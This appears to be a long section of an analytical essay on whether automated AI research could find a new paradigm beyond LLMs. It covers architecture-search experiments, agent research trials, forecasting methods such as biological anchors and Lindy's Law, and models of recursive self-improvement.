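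A design that only combines known parts can still be a big enough improvement to support premise 4, that some machine-found designs are far better than present ones. The transformer, for example, combined attention, ordinary layers of units and shortcuts between layers, which all existed before 2017. Its bold step was to leave out recurrence. So far, nobody has shown that one of these searches has found anything comparable to the transformer.

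### What a six-hour trial can miss

ASI-Arch's exploratory trials took about 10,000 GPU-hours in all, or 5.6 GPU-hours each. Each trial trained a network of 20 million weights on a billion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × weights × tokens operations, so a trial needed about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Each finalist needed about 1.2 × 10²⁰, nearly 1,000 times as many. If GPU time grew in proportion, testing all 1,773 designs at the finalists' size would have taken around 10 million GPU-hours. Training GPT-4 took about 170 million times as much computation as one exploratory trial.

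ASI-Arch dropped 423 designs after these trials, and nobody knows whether any of them would have done well at a larger size.

The designs it kept suggest how unreliable the small trials were. Of these, HyenaMAFR had the highest test score at 20 million weights, 4.09 points ahead of Gated DeltaNet, but its lead was only 1.28 points at 340 million. The design with the highest score at 340 million weights led Gated DeltaNet by 2.48 points at that size but by only 0.43 at 20 million, so a slightly stricter first stage would have discarded it.

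Some design choices help small networks but harm larger ones. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an LLM agent that worked on an image network for ten weeks, running about 100 experiments and using 2,400 GPU-hours. Most image transformers let patches of a picture attend to one another, but this network had to use attention only between feature maps, each of which records where some pattern appears in the picture.

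Three training settings had opposite effects in a network with 5.8 million weights and one with 22 million. For example, blending pairs of training pictures made the smaller network 0.68 points less accurate and the larger one 0.77 points more accurate. The larger network also had to learn 100 kinds of object instead of ten, so size may not be the only reason. The agent carried its old settings over and rechecked them only because the researchers had told it to.

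AIRA-Compose may have found designs whose advantage grows with size. Pepe and colleagues say that one of its transformers improves 54% faster than Llama 3.2 as size increases. This rate of improvement is a better measure than accuracy at one small size. But the largest networks in their study have 3 billion weights, and each design first had to do well with a few million weights.

### Why agents stay close to what works

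The ten-week experiment also records in unusual detail how an agent chooses its ideas. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 26.92 points, and 21.41 of them came from the first change the agent kept. It added a layer of ordinary units after each attention step, which transformers have had since 2017. Safdar and Saadeldin compare the agent to a well-read research assistant because it selected and adapted published ideas rather than inventing its own.

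Progress then slowed, and only six of the 29 ideas in the next long run helped, by an average of 0.17 points. The researchers responded by giving the agent access to research papers, and at the same point they gave it permission to change code. The share of its ideas that changed the network's code rose from 5% to 76%, and progress resumed. Because the two changes came together, the papers may not account for all of the improvement.

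On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, 18 ideas raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. The winning network had 20% more weights than the one it replaced, and a gain of 0.26 points is small enough to be luck. The main part it added was a known shortcut for computing attention. The agent wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another small variation on the same idea.

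The experiment's rules explain much of this caution. The agent tried one change at a time, kept it if accuracy rose and otherwise undid it. Suppose two changes each lower accuracy by one point on their own but raise it by five together. The agent would reject each one and never test them together. New paradigms may well involve such combinations, since a different learning rule might work only with a different layout. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest setting aside part of the budget for bold ideas and developing several designs separately, but they have not tested this.

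LLMs also seem to stop finding improvements while better designs remain. In the system that Jeong and colleagues built, an LLM designs a network, then turns it into a template with interchangeable parts. A conventional search, which doesn't use the research literature, then tries combinations of those parts. The LLM improved its designs quickly and then stopped making progress, but the conventional search could usually improve them further. On one image task, it reduced the error rate from 45.08% to 38.71% by swapping some blocks and adding a few steps between others. The researchers had allowed such additions because automated searches often insert parts that a human designer would not.

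This is modest evidence for premise 3, that machine search can reach designs people would not propose. The unusual part came from trying many combinations, though only after the LLM had narrowed them down to a template. The combinations were unexpected, but the changes were easy to understand.

Comparisons with the best human work are mixed. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) had LLM agents design complete methods for six tasks. One agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus, beat the best human method at recognising bird species and at labelling emotions in text. It did worse on the other four tasks, and by a wide margin at predicting which proteins are associated (0.649 against 0.766). Giving it descriptions of human methods helped on three tasks and hurt on three. Human knowledge may sometimes lead an agent away from a better approach, but with only six tasks, the split could also reflect ordinary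 variation between runs.

Agents look original on some measures. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) distinguishes ideas new to the agent from ideas new compared with human work. As agents made repeated attempts at machine-learning competitions, they produced fewer ideas that were new to them. However, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher for creativity than gold-medal human solutions on nine of ten tasks. Qwen3-32B, a much weaker model, also beat the human score on at least half the tasks and outscored GPT-5 on one. A high score therefore probably reflects how unusual a solution is more than how good it is. People who win competitions are also trying to get the best result, which often means using a standard method very well.

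### Ideas that nobody is likely to have

Artiles and colleagues search for combinations of ideas that researchers are unlikely to propose. They try to minimise a quantity they call "cognitive availability". The name comes from the availability heuristic in psychology, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

A network calculates a combination's coherence score, C, by reading the ideas one at a time and predicting the probability of each next one. C is the average logarithm of those probabilities. If three ideas get probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, C is (−2.30 − 1.61 − 3.00)/3, or −2.30. A combination of ideas that often appear together gets a score closer to zero.

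To measure availability, they train two networks to represent authors and combinations of ideas as lists of numbers. During training, they hide some of each author's past ideas and reward the networks for matching the hidden ideas to the right person. They then find the authors closest to a new combination and take their median closeness to it, so that one of the few people who publish on almost everything doesn't make an idea count as available to the whole field.

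Artiles and colleagues rank combinations by (1 − β)C + βU, where C is coherence and U is unavailability, so the choice of β can reverse the order of two combinations. Suppose a conventional combination scores 1.5 for coherence and −0.5 for unavailability on the common scale, while a stranger one scores 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 0, the conventional one ranks higher, at 1.5 to 0.5. With β = 0.7, the value they use to generate ideas, the stranger one ranks higher, at 1.2 to 0.1.

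Their most impressive result comes from setting β = 0, which switches off unavailability. They ranked 1,143,135 combinations, and the top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations from 2025. Chance would have given about 21, so they recovered them at 35.9 times the rate of chance. This shows that they can predict fairly conventional research.

Of the 1,411 combinations whose ideas had never appeared together in an earlier paper, the same ranking found 29, or 2.35 times as many as expected by chance. Raising β to 0.4 increased this to 40, or 3.24 times chance. Looking for unavailable ideas therefore helped to find new combinations, but the best list still missed more than 97% of them. At β = 0.9, the ranking found none of that year's combinations, new or old. Unavailable ideas may take people longer than a year to reach, or the highest-ranked ones may be bad. The test can't distinguish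 between these explanations because it counts an idea as a success only after people have published it.

The method is more clearly useful for variety. When Artiles and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 for 300 combinations in separate requests, they got the equivalent of 56.5 distinct ones, compared with 225.2 from their own method. Ten expert raters scored a small sample of ideas from the two sources equally, at 4.03. The researchers then had an automated system develop ten ideas from each source. Two of Claude's ideas were initially about interpreting what happens inside a network, but eight of the final reports on its ideas were. None of the ideas from the researchers' method shifted toward that topic. Two of the researchers founded a company that sells tools for discovering research ideas, so an independent test would be useful.

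Artiles and colleagues have a collection of 273 ideas, which can be combined in threes in 3,353,896 ways, and a person could read and understand any of these combinations. If every paper in the collection predated backpropagation, nobody could use such a list to propose it unless its ingredients were already there as separate ideas. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that adding new basic ideas would require a different method.

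### Research without a score

All the architecture searches try to improve a numerical score. Finding a new paradigm also means deciding which question to ask and whether an early failure should end the attempt. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using questions from two unpublished papers. One was about the personalities that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training examples.

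An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the LLM and extra money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, scores that would have been clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU systems and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were similar to those of the human researchers, and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality. The larger problem was that both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither used even half of its LLM budget.

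The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. An agent like this would probably abandon a promising new AI design if it failed its first small test, which would be a serious weakness in a search for designs that work well only at large scale.

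Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw almost all the same failures, so the problem was not limited to one model. They plan further tests with newer models. Better judgement about when to persist might help these agents more than stranger ideas would, and an agent could acquire it without changing its network's design.

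## What such a discovery would change in forecasts

Forecasters rarely treat the discovery of a new kind of AI as a separate event. Most extend a trend in what AI can do, or estimate how much computation a capable AI would need and work out when a laboratory could afford it. A new design could make either kind of forecast wrong, although the trends already reflect the effects of past discoveries, including the transformer.

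### How a new method shows up in a trend

The research organisation METR measures an AI model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Both measures are calculated the same way however the model works, so a better method of any kind raises them.

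Reasoning models are a recent test of how a change of method affects such a trend. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander counts only two kinks in the record of AI progress, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

METR estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the more recent doubling time at about four months, and the UK's AI Security Institute got a similar figure. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 11, and doubling every four months multiplies it by 64. A forecast that extended the older trend would have been too low by a factor of about six, and would have put the 64-fold gain a year and a half too late.

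Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. After April 2024, the best score on its index rose by about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than the earlier rate of about 8. By September 2026, it was about 17 points above the earlier trend, a difference as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Laboratories were also spending more on reinforcement learning and building better coding agents in those years, so reasoning may not explain all of the acceleration.

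The new method therefore appeared as a steeper line, without an obvious jump. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training computation, though the models cost more to run. Effective computation, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, has been growing by about 10.7 times a year, so a single tenfold gain is worth about one year of growth. A steeper slope matters more in the long run because it brings each later milestone forward by more than the one before.

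The next change in the trend may be harder to detect because METR's current tasks are too short to give reliable results above about 16 hours, and the best models have already reached that length.

### Anchoring on the brain

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based her 2020 "biological anchors" report on biological quantities rather than on a trend in AI's abilities. These included the computation that a human brain performs and the computation in the brains of all our evolutionary ancestors. She used each quantity to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, weighted the estimates, and worked out when somebody could afford the training run. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

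If the largest training run so far used C operations, training the AI takes F operations, and effective computation grows by a factor of g each year, the gap closes in log(F/C)/log(g) years. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, so if the AI required 10³⁵, the gap would be a factor of 10¹². Closing it would take 22 years if computation grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, as Cotra expected, or 12 years at the observed factor of 10.7.

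Most of that error came from algorithms. Cotra assumed that they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of how little compute researchers needed to match an image network from 2012. Progress on that task had slowed because it was easy by then, while language models still had plenty of room to improve. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development. Its median date was 2043, which becomes 2030 with the observed growth rates.

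Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the anchor itself was the mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict general AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people miss this only because they don't know how either kind of mind works. The amount of computation an AI needs depends on how much its builders know, so he expects the requirement to fall as knowledge accumulates, probably because somebody finds an approach that uses computing power differently.

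He also applied Cotra's assumption to the past and clearly found the implication absurd. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a result every two or three years, a network built with the methods of 2017, before the transformer, should have been able to match GPT-2 (2019) with only about twice the computation.

Gundlach and colleagues have since run something close to this test by training LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. In one of their smaller comparisons, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach the same error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2017, they estimate a gap of about 77 times. Their networks had fewer than 30 million weights, and LSTMs might do better with more careful tuning, so this estimate could be well off. But it would have to be nearly 40 times too high for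 the true gap to be a factor of two.

So Yudkowsky was right that a smooth average can be badly wrong about a particular discovery. He was less right that such a discovery couldn't be measured, because one can still express the transformer's advantage as a multiple of computation. His example of a possible new approach was the mixture of experts, a network of many smaller parts that uses only a few at a time, though he didn't expect it to succeed. It is now common in large models, and Gundlach and colleagues put its benefit at about a factor of two, which fits easily into a trend line. Alexander thinks nothing up to 2026 counts as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

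In her original report, Cotra replied to the main objection. She was estimating when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable. If somebody finds a cheaper route first, the AI arrives sooner, so her dates would be roughly the latest to expect. That holds only if the expensive route leads to transformative AI at all, and Yudkowsky suspected that GPT's design would level off not far beyond GPT-3. LLMs have gone far past that, but with reinforcement learning and other additions, so nobody has strictly tested the unmodified design. Even if her dates are a sound upper limit, forecasters can infer little from them about how much earlier the cheaper route might appear.

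### Waiting for the next paradigm

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander estimates the wait for a new paradigm from the age of the present one. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

We can derive a version of it by supposing that we are looking at the paradigm at a random moment in its life. If the paradigm is t years old, it will last more than s further years only if t is less than t/(t + s) of its whole life. Because the moment is random, the chance of that is t/(t + s), so the chance that something replaces the paradigm within s years is s/(t + s).

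LLMs date from about 2017, so t is 9. The chance of a successor within three years is 3/12, or 25%, and within nine years it is 9/18, or 50%. Deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, has a 25% chance of being replaced within a little over five years and a 50% chance within 16. He concludes that even someone who is sure LLMs can't become general AI should take seriously the possibility of general AI within a few years.

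The rule needs some additions before it gives a date for transformative AI. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that transformative AI needs a new paradigm, and a 0.4 chance that the present trend gets there within five years if it doesn't. Suppose also that a new paradigm would take two years to scale up, so somebody must find it within three years, and that the chance of this is 0.25. The total chance of transformative AI within five years is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.325. If AI made the search three times as fast, three years of searching would achieve what nine years would otherwise. The chance of finding the paradigm in time would rise to 0.5, and the total to 0.45.

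| Assumption about the new paradigm | Chance of transformative AI within five years |
|---|---|
| Cannot arrive in time | 0.20 |
| Arrives at the rule's pace, but only half of new paradigms are good enough | 0.26 |
| Arrives at the rule's pace and is good enough | 0.325 |
| The same, with the search three times as fast | 0.45 |

The inputs are invented, but the table shows which of them matter, especially the two years for scaling up. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, and if the next paradigm took as long, it would contribute nothing within a five-year window. Alexander argues that most of those five years went on building bigger computers, which now exist.

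The example also omits the possibility that a better paradigm might get there first, even if LLMs could get there alone. If the two routes are independent, the chance in that half of the calculation rises from 0.4 to 1 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.55, and the total rises from 0.325 to 0.40. This is a generous estimate of the new paradigm's chances, since it again assumes that any successor to the LLM would be good enough.

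The weakest part is the waiting-time rule. Its only input is the current paradigm's age, which depends on what one calls a paradigm. Counting from reasoning models in 2024 gives a 50% chance of a replacement within two years, while counting from the first neural networks of the 1950s gives about 7% within five. The rule also assumes that we are looking at a random moment in the paradigm's life, but people ask what will replace LLMs because LLMs are successful and some researchers think they see the limits.

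The rule does not look very informative when applied to the past. Alexander's list dates the multilayer network to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010. In 2009, the rule would have given a 2% chance of a successor within a year. One case can't refute a probability, but someone who had seen GPUs getting faster and collections of labelled pictures growing might have made a better estimate.

Alexander expects new paradigms to arrive faster than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI will soon add to it. The easiest ideas may already have been found, which would slow progress, but he argues that growth in the number of researchers usually offsets this. That may be true on average, but an average over many sciences gives only a rough estimate of when one discovery will happen.

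### What would hold a new design back

A new design can exist for years before it affects a forecast. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best idea. For example, researchers had backpropagation for training neural networks in 1986 but lacked the chips to use it well. A design that needs a tenth as many operations runs no faster if GPUs perform those operations at a tenth of the speed. It would need different chips, which take years to make, and whoever made them would want good evidence first that the design works. An automated search that scores designs by how fast they train on GPUs would probably reject such a design without anyone noticing.

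The results of Gundlach and colleagues point to a second delay. The transformer's advantage grew with computation, so it was modest in small tests. They estimate that at 2023 computing budgets, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers was worth a factor of 352. They warn that some methods may even do worse than present ones at small scale but better at large scale, so the small trials used in architecture searches would miss them.

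Their estimates also change how to read the historical trend. They account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and attribute 72% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers. Most of the other changes they tested gave less than a factor of two. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore have come from one invention whose benefits grew with computing power. In that case, the trend depends on both continued growth in computing and rare discoveries, and it could flatten if either stops.

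The measured pace of progress also depends on which models are compared. When transformers of the same design are trained on increasing amounts of computation, their efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't improve at all relative to slightly simpler transformers. A forecaster who treats the 63% as the pace of discovery would be counting the same discovery again every year.

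Laboratories may also be slow to switch. Alexander expects that if scaling ever stops working, there will be a few months of confusion while laboratories try out proposals they already have. Start-ups have more reason to try something different now, but they can rarely afford the large training runs that would show whether it works. A long wait followed by rapid adoption is therefore fairly plausible, since the big laboratories could supply the computation as soon as they were convinced.

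### When AI speeds up its own research

The effect would be larger if AI did the research that improves AI. Davidson and others have studied when this would become self-sustaining. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the pace of research. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. For example, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the previous one if r is 2, and twice as long if r is 0.5.

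Today's AI does only part of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply three numbers, each the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The first is how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort, the second is how much research effort rises with AI capability, and the third is how much AI capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. If the product exceeds 1, progress can accelerate without more people or chips.

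They estimate the first response at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. For the third response, they use Epoch's index, on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, which requires a gain of roughly 15% per point. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency would multiply research effort by only about 1.5.

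By this estimate the loop has a strength of about 0.6, which is too weak to sustain an acceleration. But if the strength stayed at 0.6 and the other inputs kept growing steadily, algorithms would eventually improve about 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as they would without the loop.

The conclusion depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms have been improving tenfold each year, counting everything done after the first stage of training. With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, the required gain falls to about 7% per point, and 9% would be more than enough. But laboratories have started to use far more computing power for AI research assistants. If research effort has grown faster than threefold a year, each unit of it has achieved less, and the required gain is higher. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors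 call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Their model also shows how a burst of progress could end. Suppose that training has two stages, each using 50 units of computation, and AI learns to improve only one. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 to 55. Even if that stage needed no computation, the total would still be 50, so the gain can never exceed a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes little time or computation, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take much more to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a similar forecast for software engineering, that AI will do best on work that needs little novel thinking and is easy to check. The search for a new design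 would then be one of the last parts of AI research to speed up. It would also be one of the most valuable, because a new design could remove the limit on gains from the other parts.

Improvements found separately may help less when combined than their individual gains imply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, they got a gain of 7.9 times, not the 21.7 times they would have got by multiplying the separate gains. If many AI researchers each found a small improvement, the combined gain could easily fall short in the same way.

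Anthropic has published figures on how much of its research AI already does. It says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* puts the earlier share at under 5% and reports that code output per person has risen eightfold. In September, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

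Research involves more than writing code, so eight times as much code need not produce eight times the progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a figure of about 4 times from Anthropic. METR has also tested AI on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, with each 1% improvement taking roughly 16 hours of work. The Decoder reports that six AI models tried to improve on a recent record, and that AI agents have so far made only small contributions.

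The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that an acceleration has begun. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he sees OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Todd had earlier thought it too soon to tell, writing in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one very capable model might only reflect an unusually large training run. Epoch's index supports these doubts so far. It has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024 and has not sped up again as Claude's share of the research has grown.

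Acceleration may take months to show, because today's research goes into models that come out months later. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how a feedback loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and how progress can be rapid without such a loop. Improvements that spread between laboratories can also make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single laboratory is. Measuring only one company's loop could therefore give a false sense of security.

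### What current forecasts assume

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than 20 years, partly because they are about different things. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an "Automated Coder". The forecasting site Metaculus collects predictions from the public on two kinds of general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) about a much more demanding kind.

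| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Daniel Kokotajlo) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes several tests, including a conversation test and a school mathematics exam | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including putting together a complicated model car | October 2032 |
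| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The last two rows apply only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that such AI exists. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance of that happening. Half of that probability falls by 2050, so their overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. The institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

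Kokotajlo's date depends most on the present paradigm. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward from late 2029, and a later update made the group's dates slightly earlier again. The group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective computation an Automated Coder would need. If LLMs stalled, the relationship between time horizons and computation would no longer hold. Some of the forecast is also intuition. According to AI Futures Project, his colleague Eli Lifland says that, outside the model, their biggest difference on this milestone is a feeling about how far progress in coding agents will go.

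An Automated Coder is also not the same as transformative change. It could be a familiar kind of LLM that then helps find a new paradigm, but the same forecast could be right even if no new paradigm follows. What happens afterwards would depend on how well such systems choose research directions, and Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about that too.

The questions from Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute don't specify how the AI has to work, so a machine with a completely unfamiliar design would count as much as an LLM. In principle, the forecast dates already account for every possible paradigm. But forecasters get most of their evidence from LLM test results, and a median date doesn't show how much weight they gave to designs nobody has invented.

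### Sooner, more suddenly or less predictably

Discovering a more efficient design could bring transformative AI sooner without making its arrival more abrupt. The time saved depends on how much more efficient the design is and how quickly effective computation would have grown without it.

| Gain from the new design | Time saved if growth is 10.7 times a year | Time saved if growth is 3 times a year |
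|---|---|---|
| 10 times, the estimate for reasoning models | 1.0 year | 2.1 years |
| 77 times, the estimate for transformers in 2017 | 1.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 1,000 times, Byrnes's guess for brain-like AI | 2.9 years | 6.3 years |

At the recent pace, even a thousandfold gain equals only about three years of progress. It would equal about six years if progress slowed to half that pace, for example because laboratories ran short of power or money. A new design therefore matters less to someone who expects the present trend to continue than to someone who expects it to slow. The table can't cover a design that does things an LLM could not do with any amount of computation, the case that worried Yudkowsky most.

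How abrupt the change would be depends on how quickly the gain arrives. Spread over five years, a thousandfold gain would raise yearly growth in effective computation from 10.7 times to about 43 times, and people would see a steeper line, as they did after 2024. If the gain came within three months, it would be a thousandfold jump in a period when the trend alone would less than double effective computation. Greenblatt expects something close to the five-year case, and Byrnes something close to the three-month case. The transformer's gain took years to build up because it grew with computation, which supports Greenblatt's view, but a design that needed only a few GPUs would not depend on larger computers.

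The largest effect may be on uncertainty. For someone who thinks a successor to the LLM is necessary, the waiting-time rule gives a 25% chance of it by 2029, 50% by 2035 and 75% only by 2053, not counting any time to scale it up. Most of that spread comes after the median. In a discussion of its model, AI Futures Project similarly notes that evidence for later dates could leave a forecaster less confident, partly because computing power and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly further into the future. If LLMs stalled now, the median date would move back by years, but a forecaster using this rule would still have to allow a 25% chance that their successor was less than three years away.
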